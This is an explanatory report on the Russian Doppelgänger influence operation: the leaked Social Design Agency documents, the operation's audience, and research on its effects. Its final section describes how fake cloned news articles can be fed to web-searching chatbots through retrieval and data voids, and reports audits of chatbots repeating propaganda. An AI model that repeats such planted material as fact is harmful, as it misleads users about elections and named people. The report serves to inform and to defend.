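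SDA monitors opinion leaders before its writers produce material. According to a company presentation described by Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, 24 employees monitor more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. In a 26-page manual for a campaign in Ukraine, SDA specified articles of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, each with ten comments and three teasers for social networks. After platforms began blocking its sites, SDA planned to post 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany.

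The size of the staff depends on who is counted. Britain sanctioned 49 SDA employees in May 2026, according to the UK government's *New UK action against foreign information warfare*, while The Insider counts hundreds of people in the wider team that the Presidential Administration oversees. The known payments are modest, with translation invoices in the thousands of dollars and SDA and Structura reportedly spending hundreds of dollars a day to promote their posts.

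### What the chats from 2025 add

A smaller leak in 2026 provided evidence from the client's side. The Estonian outlet Delfi obtained files from a workplace chat platform that both Kremlin and SDA employees used, and shared them with other newsrooms. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes conversations among people using names such as "Bruce Lee" and "Immanuel Kant". A leaked spreadsheet identifies one of them, "Kristin Kiler", as Sofia Zakharova. According to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, most of the documents are her correspondence.

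In the chats, Zakharova dealt with funding and discussed individual projects. She told a colleague that they were waiting for approval from "SVK". After the 2024 leak, she asked why Gambashidze had taken notes on "all the closed-door meetings regarding the international project". Her question shows that an official on the government side treated the notes as real. A colleague also told her how often Gambashidze came to the office.

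The chats make the link between SDA and the Presidential Administration the best-supported part of the chain, and extend the evidence from 2022 and 2023 into 2025. Kiriyenko's own role is slightly less certain because both sets of documents identify him mostly by his initials, though it is very unlikely that another senior official shares them.

Bloomberg checked the leak against historical internet records. It found records for 42 websites visible in the screenshots, nearly all of them hosted at one Russian IP address that also appears in the files. These records would be hard to fake and prove that the sites existed, but they do not prove that every chat is genuine. Watson's *Une fuite révèle les plans de Poutine en Europe* reports that Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who had studied the first leak, had little doubt that the new documents were authentic. Most of the documents have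 no SDA logo, and Laine and colleagues often could not tell whether SDA, the Presidential Administration or somebody else had written them.

The 73 documents date from May 2023 to April 2026, so they are too old to show who ordered the October posts. No instruction from the Presidential Administration to publish them is known, and the case that it ordered them is based on its established role in the operation.

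### The Insider's investigation

On 21 October 2026, five days after Alethea's findings, The Insider published *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation that describes hacked correspondence between SDA and the Presidential Administration. According to the article, SDA is part of a larger organisation that Kiriyenko's office and Gambashidze set up in 2022. The organisation also draws on Foreign Ministry staff, political strategists and propagandists from the Russian outlet Readovka.

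Kiriyenko's subordinates divide the work by target. Adnkronos' *Fake news, così la Russia punta a influenzare l'Italia*, an Italian account of the investigation, names Zakharova as the supervisor for Western countries and Aleksandr Kharichev for Ukraine. In June 2024 Kharichev took charge of a new directorate in the Presidential Administration that monitors and analyses "social processes". Adnkronos also presents the early plan for five countries as Kiriyenko's own, which seems to conflict with Gambashidze's note that others had talked Kiriyenko into it.

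Dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026) reports that the team recruited mainly former diplomats and students and graduates of MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Foreign Ministry staff, for its "European counter-campaign". Lyndell also names Security Council staff among the operatives. People with this background are more likely than casual recruits to know the languages and politics of the countries they write about. Explainer's *The Return of the "Doppelganger"* gives some support to the account of recruitment by quoting an MGIMO graduate, under a changed name, who worked for ANO Dialog and joined the project in 2023.

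The team called its fakes "augmented reality" and matched each one to an audience. One, aimed at "all working people", falsely claimed that refugees in Germany received medical care first. Another, aimed at people of Turkish background, falsely claimed that Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock had proposed raiding every mosque in Germany. Staff had instructions for adding objects to real footage, making deepfakes and staging scenes. They filmed some scenes in Russia on sets meant to look like Italy, Germany or England.

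The team also planned to use people who didn't know whom they were working for. In Italy it proposed paying bloggers for comic sketches about the harm done by sanctions on Russia. According to one internal note, the main thing was that the bloggers should not find out who had commissioned the work. At that point they thought it was an Italian political party.

The separate campaign against Ukraine began in early 2023 under the code name "uganda". Its aims, set by Kiriyenko, were to discredit the country's leaders, divide its elites, demoralise its soldiers and disrupt civilian life. When Defence Minister Oleksii Reznikov faced a procurement scandal that year, sites associated with SDA falsely claimed that his family had bought property in Cannes, Dubai and Madrid. Planners also suggested Telegram channels that would win Ukrainians' trust with real news and then add small amounts of propaganda.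 Dekoder says it is unclear whether anyone created them.

Some of the work was offline. According to The Insider, the only source for this claim, members of the team ran training camps that prepared people for sabotage, from interfering in Moldova's elections to staging provocations in Western Europe. The Delfi leak supports the wider claim about physical operations. It contains an internal report, with previously unpublished photographs, on the severed pig heads that a group left outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court convicted three men over the incident and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The photographs suggest that whoever wrote the report had access to the perpetrators, but not that SDA gave them orders.

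### What remains unverified

Much of The Insider's account agrees with the affidavit and the Delfi leak, including on the roles of Kiriyenko, Zakharova and Gambashidze. This makes the correspondence more credible, but less so if the journalists and the FBI worked partly from the same files. Dekoder's summary of the investigation mentions no independent check of the correspondence like Bloomberg's check of the Delfi files. Apart from the anonymous MGIMO graduate, the account of the European team and its recruits also depends largely on The Insider.

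Lyndell sometimes credits Doppelgänger with too much. The article opens with a false story that a yacht had been bought for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which American politicians repeated in late 2023. The story had appeared on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by John Mark Dougan, whom researchers connect with Storm-1516. SDA collected the politicians' posts, along with attempts to debunk the story, in a folder about "the work of the Doppelgänger group" for the Presidential Administration. SDA may have helped spread the story or taken credit for somebody else's success.

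The same folder included reports on the Stars of David painted in Paris in 2023. According to the article's introduction, Russian agents painted the stars and the team's bots amplified them online. A picture caption attributes the painting to Doppelgänger too, but the introduction is closer to VIGINUM's findings.

Doppelgänger and Storm-1516 may still share a supervisor. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject interprets the Delfi files as evidence that Storm-1516 coordinated with the Presidential Administration. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, SDA also kept a report on another fake about Zelensky, which "project contractors" had spread abroad. A shared supervisor would explain why such stories appear in SDA's files even if the two operations are separate.

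Some evidence also links the campaign to the Russian military. CORRECTIV traced an IP address used in the campaign to an employee of the Russian Defence Ministry's communications directorate, according to The Insider's *German investigative journalists confirm Doppelgänger bot network's digital trails*. This makes Alethea's earlier suspicion of GRU involvement somewhat more plausible, although the GRU is only one part of the ministry. An IP address may identify who provided a connection, but it doesn't show who chose the messages. The documents point much more directly to Kiriyenko's office as the source of political direction.

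### Why the Kremlin uses a contractor

Russia had outsourced influence operations before SDA. The best-known contractor was Yevgeny Prigozhin of the troll factory. His companies won government catering contracts worth hundreds of billions of roubles, according to Shekhovtsov's *The Kremlin's New Contractors*. Gambashidze, who also accompanied members of the Russian parliament on trips abroad, had a background in managing election campaigns. Russians call people in this trade political technologists. Cardiff University's *Putin's 'Little Grey Men'* (2024) describes how a small number of them gain status and wealth from influence operations for the state.

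Hiring such a company gives officials skills that a ministry may lack and someone else to blame if the work goes wrong. It should also make the state's role easier to deny, but these officials gave up much of that deniability by discussing projects with the contractor in meetings where he took notes, and later on a shared chat platform.

The contractor needs the client to believe the work is succeeding, and the client can't easily check. Gambashidze told the Presidential Administration that after two years Doppelgänger had become the only way to influence the Western public without the label of Russian propaganda. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a company video in the style of a film trailer, in which Gambashidze, wearing a camouflage hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops", takes off his sunglasses and sits down at a computer. In text on the screen, the company promises "300 media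 outlets" and "20 think tanks".

Exposure by Western researchers can serve the same purpose. One SDA document listed 15 publications about Doppelgänger, including some from Meta and Le Monde, as evidence that the West was seriously worried about the project's effectiveness. This fits Pamment and Tsurtsumia's conclusion about countermeasures. In October 2024, a month after the Justice Department published the affidavit, Gambashidze received a Russian state medal.

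SDA's documents are therefore most reliable where the company had little to gain by exaggerating. Invoices, routine instructions and a client's complaints are good evidence of who worked for whom. The company's claims of success are much weaker evidence that the operation worked.

Plans are evidence of intent, but some may never have been carried out. SDA once proposed a network of 200 X accounts, four for each American state, that would gain a million followers within a year. The proposal shows what the company was willing to offer, but SDA may never have built the network. A leaked plan to vandalise a Paris statue of Charles de Gaulle, using people who believed they were working for Ukraine, apparently came to nothing.

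Evidence of other plans has surfaced outside SDA's files. Gambashidze's notes from the early meetings include a call for influencers, "a lot of them and everywhere", and a proposal to have a French businessman give an interview to RRN, the operation's pro-Russian news site. Cristo (2026) reports in *Revealed* that a hack of RRN has since exposed how the site approached hundreds of Russia-friendly Western commentators. The operation therefore did try to recruit Western voices, whether or not every commentator knew who was behind the site.

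### Russia's denials

The people involved have said very little in public. Neither the Presidential Administration nor SDA responded to Laine and colleagues in 2026, and Gambashidze had not answered reporters about the first leak. SDA's silence is not an admission, because a company under sanctions has little reason to talk to foreign journalists.

In April 2024, a relative of Gambashidze with American citizenship told the FBI that Gambashidze knew about the sanctions and had said that "what they say about me is not completely true". This is the nearest thing to a denial from him, and he apparently did not specify which part was false. Maria Zakharova of the Russian foreign ministry issued a broader denial in August 2026, but it concerned French allegations about the 2027 elections and did not address the documents linking SDA to Kiriyenko.

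## How many people it reached and whether it changed anything

SDA's client could not easily check whether the company's work was succeeding, and neither can outsiders. The published numbers measure different things. Output is what the operators post, reach is how many people see it, engagement is how many react (for example with a like, reply or click), and effect is any change in what people think or do. Alethea's estimate of 150,000 quote-posts measures only output.

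The view count that X displays on each post is the usual substitute for reach, but it is only a rough guide. X counts repeat views by the same user, and a view may mean only that someone scrolled past the post. The count can also be inflated artificially.

### The October posts

Alethea found that each reply drew minimal views. Its list of key figures covers accounts, domains and quote-posts, but not views, likes or clicks. NEWSru.co.il, relaying an Israeli account of the findings, reported that the fake accounts themselves did most of the spreading.

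Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, nevertheless thinks some of the messages got through. According to LB.ua, she told the New York Times that individual posts drew few views or reactions, but that the campaign could have reached an audience, given the number of posts and of comments under them.

If each of the 150,000 quote-posts had appeared on only two screens, they would have received 300,000 views in total, or 1.5 million at ten screens each. Each reply also had at least one likely reader, the user notified of it, so there could have been as many as 150,000 notifications.

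Far fewer people probably read them. Many of the recipients were politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, which get too many notifications to look at them all. X also lets users mute notifications from new accounts and from accounts with the default profile picture, and nearly all the amplifiers were new and had the default picture. By 10 October, about three-quarters of the quote-posts had disappeared.

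The comments are weaker evidence than the number of posts because the amplifiers may have produced them, in which case they are just more output and don't show that the operation had an audience. Comments from real users would count as engagement, but Alethea found little of that.

Alliance4Europe's figures for France allow a better test. Its 639 Doppelgänger messages from a six-week period drew about 7.4 million views, an average of 11,600 each. If Alethea's 50 or so seed posts averaged the same number, they drew about 580,000 views in total. This estimate is crude because a few popular messages can raise an average a lot, and some views may have come from bots. But it suggests Kaplan is right about reach, at least in the limited sense that some people saw the messages.

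A few hundred thousand views on X could have led to thousands of visits to the fake articles or almost none. The operators may know more than the researchers about how many people clicked through, because they have used a kind of redirect software that counts clicks.

### Other operations in the same weeks

Storm-1516's fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seems to have drawn far more views than anything in Doppelgänger's wave. It had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to a count by Alethea reported by KPBS. A later IBTimes UK article, *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), cites a figure of more than 1.3 million for one post. X removed the original posts, but copies were still circulating a week after the first one appeared, some with hundreds of shares.

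The shares matter more than the difference in views. The three large accounts that posted the video showed it to their own followers, while Doppelgänger's amplifiers had to rely on other people's threads. Bots helped spread the Talarico video too, so some of its views may be artificial.

Storm-1516 has done well in France for some time. NewsGuard counted 55.8 million views for five of its false stories that appeared between December 2024 and March 2025. That is more than seven times the total for the 639 Doppelgänger messages that Alliance4Europe studied, but it covers a longer period. The weekly averages are roughly 3 million views for Storm-1516 and 1.2 million for Doppelgänger. This comparison is only approximate, since the two groups may have counted views differently. It does suggest that Doppelgänger can accumulate a respectable total from hundreds of posts that each get relatively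 few views.

View counts for the Matryoshka network's videos appear to be inflated. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* summarises a Bloomberg analysis of 130 fake videos and newspaper pages that the network published between 10 September and 9 October. One video, which falsely accused Senator Amy Klobuchar of taking $72 million in suspicious donations, had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts. Another gained 50,839 views in 20 minutes but only one repost. Antibot4Navalny, which tracks Russian bots, saw counts climb to as many as 200,000 in the first hour and then abruptly stop, a pattern that is rare for posts that spread from person to person.

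The fake Mother Jones video had 155,000 views within a day on one account and 50,000 on another. Both numbers are very close to those in Bloomberg's examples, as one would expect if somebody were adding views in fixed amounts. Four counts are too few to prove this, but disinformation researchers also told Mother Jones that the numbers probably exaggerated the video's real audience.

It is unclear who inflated the counts or whether they paid a supplier to do it. High counts could have helped the operators by making videos look popular to other users or by impressing a client who judges the work by its numbers.

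In Israel, the company Golden Owl attributed at least 4.7 million views to an Iranian-linked network. The same users can account for many of those views, so fewer than 4.7 million of Israel's about ten million people may have seen the material. The total covers a whole network, so it is more comparable to the 7.4 million French views than to the count for one video.

| Operation | What researchers counted | Result | Main weakness as a measure of reach |
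|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger, October wave | Quote-posts in three days | 150,000 (estimated) | Measures output only |
| Doppelgänger, France | Views of 639 messages from six weeks | 7.4 million | May include bots and repeat views |
| Storm-1516, United States | Views of one video in 24 hours | About 857,000 | Bots also shared it |
| Matryoshka, United States | Views of one video | 155,300, with two likes | Almost certainly inflated |
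| Iranian-linked network, Israel | Views of the network's material | At least 4.7 million | Total views, not people |

Among these operations, the evidence of a large human audience in the American campaign is strongest for Storm-1516. The evidence from the same weeks is consistent with Doppelgänger reaching a modest audience in France and a smaller one with the October wave.

### Earlier assessments

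Recorded Future reached a similar conclusion about Doppelgänger in *Sombres Influences*, published two days before the first round of the French parliamentary election in June 2024. Thousands of automated accounts, and possibly tens of thousands, had promoted about twenty articles on clones of the Le Point and Le Parisien websites since Macron called the vote, but Recorded Future judged that the impact on voters was very likely negligible. It noted that more effective networks build an audience over time or have people run the personas by hand, while Doppelgänger's operators kept using automated accounts to spam other people's threads.

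Shortly before Germany's federal election in February 2025, Recorded Future (2025) made a similar judgement, finding that Russian operations, including Doppelgänger, had very likely not changed voters' behaviour in any meaningful way. The company was more guarded about the United States. In August 2024, before the presidential election, Recorded Future (2024) wrote that the Russian networks were falling short of single-handedly manipulating broad American opinion. An operation could fall well short of that and still influence some voters.

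These assessments agree, but they all come from one company and predate the votes. In the French case, the company inferred a lack of effect largely from a lack of engagement. That inference is reasonable, but people can read and remember a post without engaging with it.

Advertising gave the operators one of their better results in France. Between 21 and 24 June 2024, they paid Facebook to promote an article on a clone of the women's magazine Psychologies. The advertisements reached more than 83,000 people before Meta disabled them. This figure counts individual people rather than views, so it measures reach much better than most of the figures from X. But the article consisted of cheap beauty tips, with a remark that sanctions, inflation and war were no excuse for neglecting one's looks. Even readers who opened it may not have noticed its political message.

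### What SDA claimed

SDA's own numbers are much larger. In 2024, Laine and Morozova reported on leaked files in which the company claimed its bots had written 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year. That is about 280,000 a day, more than five times the average daily output that Alethea estimated for the October wave.

The claimed 8.5 million comments a month is about 140 times the 60,000 a month that SDA planned to post in France and Germany. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for comments in other countries. SDA may have counted every automated repost as a comment in one document and only written comments in the other. It may also have exaggerated to impress its client.

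Even if SDA did post 33.9 million comments, that figure does not measure how many people read them. SDA's list of Western publications about Doppelgänger likewise shows only that researchers and journalists were paying attention.

SDA's claims to have changed public opinion would be even harder to test. Support for Ukraine, for example, can fall because of the cost of living, the course of the war or what a country's own politicians say, and a contractor can take credit for the fall whatever caused it.

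### Studies of propaganda and voters

To find out whether propaganda changes anyone's mind, researchers need to know who saw it and what those people thought before and after. The best-known attempt concerns the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory, and the 2016 American election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, Nature Communications) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans repeatedly and used data on the accounts they followed on Twitter (now X) to estimate how many posts from the Russian accounts had appeared in each person's timeline.

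One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw far more of them than other people did. Posts from American politicians and news organisations greatly outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) studied the same Russian organisation in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, using data from late 2017 on 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter. They found that interacting with the organisation's accounts, a stronger form of contact than having a post in one's timeline, had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people most likely to interact with the accounts were already very interested in politics and mostly followed people who agreed with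 them, so there may have been little left to change.

Neither study was an experiment, and neither can exclude a small effect. A change in one voter in a thousand could decide a very close race, but it would be almost impossible to detect with 1,500 respondents. Both studies also cover only Twitter. But the troll factory's staff had spent years building accounts that real Americans chose to follow, which gave them closer contact with voters than Doppelgänger's amplifiers achieved. Textless replies from empty accounts are unlikely to have worked better.

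Other research has found that Russian propaganda can persuade people who watch it. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) showed Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Support for the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, even among people who knew that the Russian government financed RT. However, the researchers put the material in front of their subjects, while X users can scroll past a reply.

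*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Ukraine's 2014 elections by comparing places that could receive Russian television with similar places where the terrain blocked the signal. Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. It worked best on viewers who already leaned towards Russia, and sometimes had the opposite effect on those strongly against Russia.

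These results probably differ because Russian television had a regular audience that watched for hours, while most of the Americans in the Twitter studies saw few of the troll factory's posts among many others. Doppelgänger's main obstacle is therefore probably getting attention. Its messages could still reinforce what some readers already believe, as Darren Linvill argues.

### Whether exposure helps the operators

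If Doppelgänger reaches so few people, publicity about it may do more harm than the posts themselves. Recorded Future warned before the 2024 French election of "perception hacking", in which people make an operation seem more powerful than it is by overstating its achievements. Thomas Rid, who studied the first SDA leak, argued in Foreign Affairs that year that anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost. Pamment and Tsurtsumia similarly found that SDA turned Western countermeasures to its own advantage.

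Press coverage of the October wave gives some support to this criticism. NEWSru.co.il began its story with the thousand fake accounts and the 150,000 posts, and mentioned the low engagement only at the end. Alethea had put both the volume and the low engagement in its opening summary, but the large number is more likely to attract readers. Many of them will have come away thinking that 150,000 messages reached voters.

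The opposing argument is that secrecy would protect the operators. Platforms and publishers need account names and web addresses before they can act, and readers can't watch for a cloned newspaper site if they don't know it exists. About six weeks after warning about perception hacking, Recorded Future advised governments and companies to publicly identify and refute false election stories, saying this would probably make the stories less effective. The warning and the advice are compatible if researchers report the size of the audience as prominently as the size of the network.

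An operation with a tiny audience may still do damage that view counts miss. Kaplan told the New York Times that even posts with little engagement can be useful to the operators if they help undermine trust, and that spreading falsehoods is much easier than breaking into other people's accounts. Recorded Future similarly wrote in 2024 that election-related influence activities can harm trust in democratic institutions even if they don't succeed.

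The posts could plausibly reduce trust in the elections, but only among people who see them or hear about them. With an audience this small, people are more likely to hear about them from the news, so the concern about trust is partly a reason for more careful coverage. The argument would be stronger if surveys showed that the October posts, or reports about them, had made voters more suspicious of the elections.

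Doppelgänger's persistence is a more convincing reason to worry. The operation is cheap compared with a national election campaign, and the operators can afford hundreds of failures if one message eventually reaches a large audience. Recorded Future's 2025 assessment of Germany warned of such a "breakout" and gave as an example a video attacking USAID, the American foreign-aid agency. The video, a forged E! News report claiming that the agency had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine, spread widely after Elon Musk shared it. However, it came from Matryoshka, not Doppelgänger, and Musk did more to spread it than bots did.

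The closest Doppelgänger has come to a breakout may be the Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris in 2023, which its bots helped publicize by spreading pictures of them. The stars were real and frightening, so they would have become news without the bots. The operators have been trying since 2022, and the lack of a clearer example suggests that a breakout is possible but unlikely for any given wave.

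Fake stories can harm the people named in them even if they reach few people and change no votes. A fake newscast attributed to Storm-1516 used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, to accuse Brown of misconduct. According to IBTimes UK, Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims were completely false and damaged both their reputations. Doppelgänger's operators put reporters' names on articles those reporters never wrote, giving them a similar complaint.

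### After the Israeli and American votes

By early December 2026, apparently nobody had published an estimate of Doppelgänger's effect on either election. The results are weak evidence of that effect. Democrats won both chambers of Congress comfortably, so if the operators wanted to turn Americans against Democrats, they did not get the result they wanted. But some Democrats might have won by more without the foreign campaigns, so their victory does not show that the operators had no effect.

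The American margins make it unlikely that Doppelgänger decided who controlled Congress. It would have needed to affect several races in the same direction, and its amplifiers did not favor contested states. An effect on a single close race is harder to rule out, but there is no evidence of one.

It is unclear what result in Israel would count as a success for Doppelgänger. According to the INSS study, changing votes was at most a secondary aim of the foreign campaigns it examined. Netanyahu's bloc lost seats, but no bloc won a majority. Likud's claim that the election was stolen may have damaged Israelis' trust in the vote, but nothing connects that claim to Doppelgänger's posts.

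American intelligence agencies may never say whether Doppelgänger changed anything. In their January 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, they expressly did not assess its effect on the outcome, because analysing American politics and public opinion is not their job. They can more easily judge whether anyone tampered with the voting itself. According to KPBS, Representative Jim Himes told reporters before the 2026 midterms that nothing suggested foreign countries had either the capability or the intent to do so. Any effect would therefore have had to come through voters' decisions, and measuring it would require before-and-after data on individuals, like the data Eady and colleagues used.

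France is the best remaining place to collect such data, since its presidential election is not until April 2027. Researchers could survey the same X users several times before the vote and record which Doppelgänger posts appear on their screens. They would need many thousands of participants, because most would probably never see a Doppelgänger post.

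## AI-made content and the risk that chatbots repeat the fake articles

Doppelgänger's operators used AI to make at least one picture in the October wave. Alethea also warned that chatbots that search the web could find the fake articles and repeat them as news.

### What the operators made with AI

The operators built the posts of 9 October around an image, which Alethea calls AI-generated, of a Democratic donkey tearing up an Israeli flag. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph, so the software probably did more to save them the cost of a cartoonist than to deceive anyone. NEWSru.co.il illustrated its article about the network with an image credited to ChatGPT.

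Alethea's findings don't establish whether a language model wrote the posts or the articles. The operators could have produced them without one. A person with good English and French could write 50 posts of a sentence or two in a day, and a company that pays for translations could easily produce three or four Hebrew articles a week.

The amplifiers posted no text, but the more than 400 fake accounts in PromptPasta, a network that Alethea described in 2025, used language models to write varied replies about American politics. Identical replies would have given the accounts away.

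The clearest evidence that Doppelgänger's operators have used language models comes from OpenAI, which reported in May 2024 that they had used its models to write comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and the humour site 9GAG. They had also used the models to translate and edit articles, generate headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts. They may well still work this way, perhaps with another company's models, but nobody has shown that they used language models for the October material.

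The operation was already using AI-generated images by 2024, when DFRLab examined a fake Washington Post article with an AI-generated picture of Joe Biden losing a race to Donald Trump. Shomrim's *The Chaos Machine* describes AI-generated videos in a campaign against American Jews that followed the fake Walla! and Mako articles, though it attributes the campaign only to groups with links to Russia.

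Matryoshka and Storm-1516 relied more heavily on AI than Doppelgänger did in October 2026, because they mainly produced faked videos. Doppelgänger even used less AI than before in one respect, since hardly any of its amplifier accounts still had AI-generated faces as profile pictures.

### From a fake article to a chatbot's answer

Google had indexed at least 12 of the fabricated articles, according to NEWSru.co.il's account of Alethea's findings. Alethea thought that chatbots might cite them in answers about the election, "especially Grok", the chatbot built into X. Nobody had found a case of this happening.

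Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, points out that an attacker can exploit it without touching the model, by changing what the search finds. With the October articles, it could happen like this:

1. Google's crawler visits the Walla! clone and adds an article to the search index.
2. Somebody asks a chatbot whether 19 Democratic senators want sanctions on Israel over building in E1.
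3. The chatbot runs a search, and the fake article comes up because it matches the question almost word for word.
4. The chatbot reads the page, which has Walla!'s name on it, and answers that Walla! reported the story.

The reader now gets the claim from a chatbot that appears to have checked it, along with the name of a well-known news site. Only someone who inspects the link can see the odd domain ending.

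Google's index matters most directly for Google's own products and doesn't show whether Grok would find the same pages. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that Grok was the only one of four chatbots to cite individual X posts, so it could pick up the personas' messages as well as the articles. In June 2025 DFRLab analysed more than 100,000 X posts and found that Grok had given inaccurate and conflicting fact-checks about the Israel–Iran war. Grok is not the only chatbot at risk, since ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources in the ISD test.

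### Why rare questions are the risky ones

If someone asks a chatbot whether American support for Israel is falling, a search will find many genuine articles, and a dozen fakes are unlikely to affect the answer. The danger is greater when the question concerns a detail that only the fakes mention. Researchers call this lack of reliable information a data void.

A single page can be enough to fill a data void, a topic with little other information online. Myle reports in *Google's AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* that a journalist published a blog post falsely claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater, and Google's AI search features were repeating the claim within 24 hours. In a Russian example from *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), after a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named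 Jepp Hansen. Because Hansen did not exist, there was almost nothing else to find under that name, and several chatbots repeated the story.

Google has objected that the questions in such tests are "rare" and unlike normal use, and the results should not be presented as the error rate of everyday answers. But a person who sees a strange claim on X and wants to check it will ask this sort of question. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that 42% of American adults now use chatbots to search for information. The October posts had a small audience, so few people probably asked chatbots about them, but those who did were the most likely to get a fake article in reply.

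### What the audits found

Most tests of chatbots on Russian propaganda concern the Pravda network, which is separate from Doppelgänger. The network consists of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles on these sites in 2025.

The best-known test is NewsGuard's audit of March 2025. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, and that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. One question was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", about Trump's social network. Zelenskyy had not banned it, but six of the chatbots explained the ban as if it were real, according to the news site Nukta.

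A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each. Some of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit, some concerned widely debunked claims, and others matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

Maristany de las Casas tested chatbots with questions on five topics related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages. The wording ranged from neutral ("What are the main obstacles to peace in the Ukraine-Russia war?") to loaded ("Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?") to requests for evidence to support a fixed opinion.

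Three tests from 2026 are more useful for judging current systems. In April, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude for NewsGuard in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*. In July, NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare six chatbots with ordinary search engines (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The British think tank Demos tested models from five companies on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned organisation that Prigozhin founded, as reported by Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

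| Test | Answers or questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, ten chatbots | About a third of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 answers, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 answers, four chatbots | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 20 typical questions about pro-Kremlin claims, Claude | 15% repeated the claim |
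| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, six chatbots | About three-quarters of answers debunked the claim |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 3,000 answers, five models | 16.6% served the propaganda; 30.9% did not disclose the source's status; 52% rejected or debunked the claim |

The table can't be read as a trend, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. An answer that cites the Russian broadcaster RT to contradict it counts in the ISD test but not in Marchl and colleagues' figure. The results also depend on how questions are worded. In the ISD test, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources 11% of the time when asked neutral questions and 24% of the time when asked the most slanted ones.

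Some of the samples are also very small. The 15% for Claude is three answers out of 20, and two would have made it 10%. Marchl and colleagues call the 15% a sharp increase from earlier audits, in which Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources 4% of the time.

Chatbots rank differently depending on the test. In August 2025 the answer engine Perplexity repeated false claims almost half the time, according to The Decoder's account of a NewsGuard audit. Two months later, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) rated Perplexity the best of four assistants at choosing credible sources. A chatbot that generally chooses good sources can still fail on a question designed to lead it to bad ones.

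OpenAI objected that the Demos test used a model it had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and has since retired. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These objections are reasonable, so the results are better evidence of what a model does without the product's safeguards than of what most users see.

In NPR's comparison, the chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, counting a page as a failure if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the results, which appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, did worse than either, although Google's still debunked most of the claims. Since the October fakes are in Google's index, these summaries may be a more direct route to the public than Grok.

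### Deliberate seeding or gaps in the news

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite Russian propaganda. NewsGuard argued that the Pravda network publishes so much in order to reach AI models, a tactic others call "LLM grooming". The material could get into a model's training data, or a chatbot could find it in a live search.

There is some evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, whom researchers link to Storm-1516, told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Miller cites a technical audit of the websites that carried the Foundation's material, which found that 98% of the pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. Many ordinary websites that want readers give the same permission, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

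The evidence most closely tied to Doppelgänger comes from the SDA files that leaked in 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine, they describe fake Wikipedia-style sites meant to influence AI as well as human readers. If SDA was behind those sites, it was already thinking about chatbots, but nothing shows that it built the three news clones to influence chatbots.

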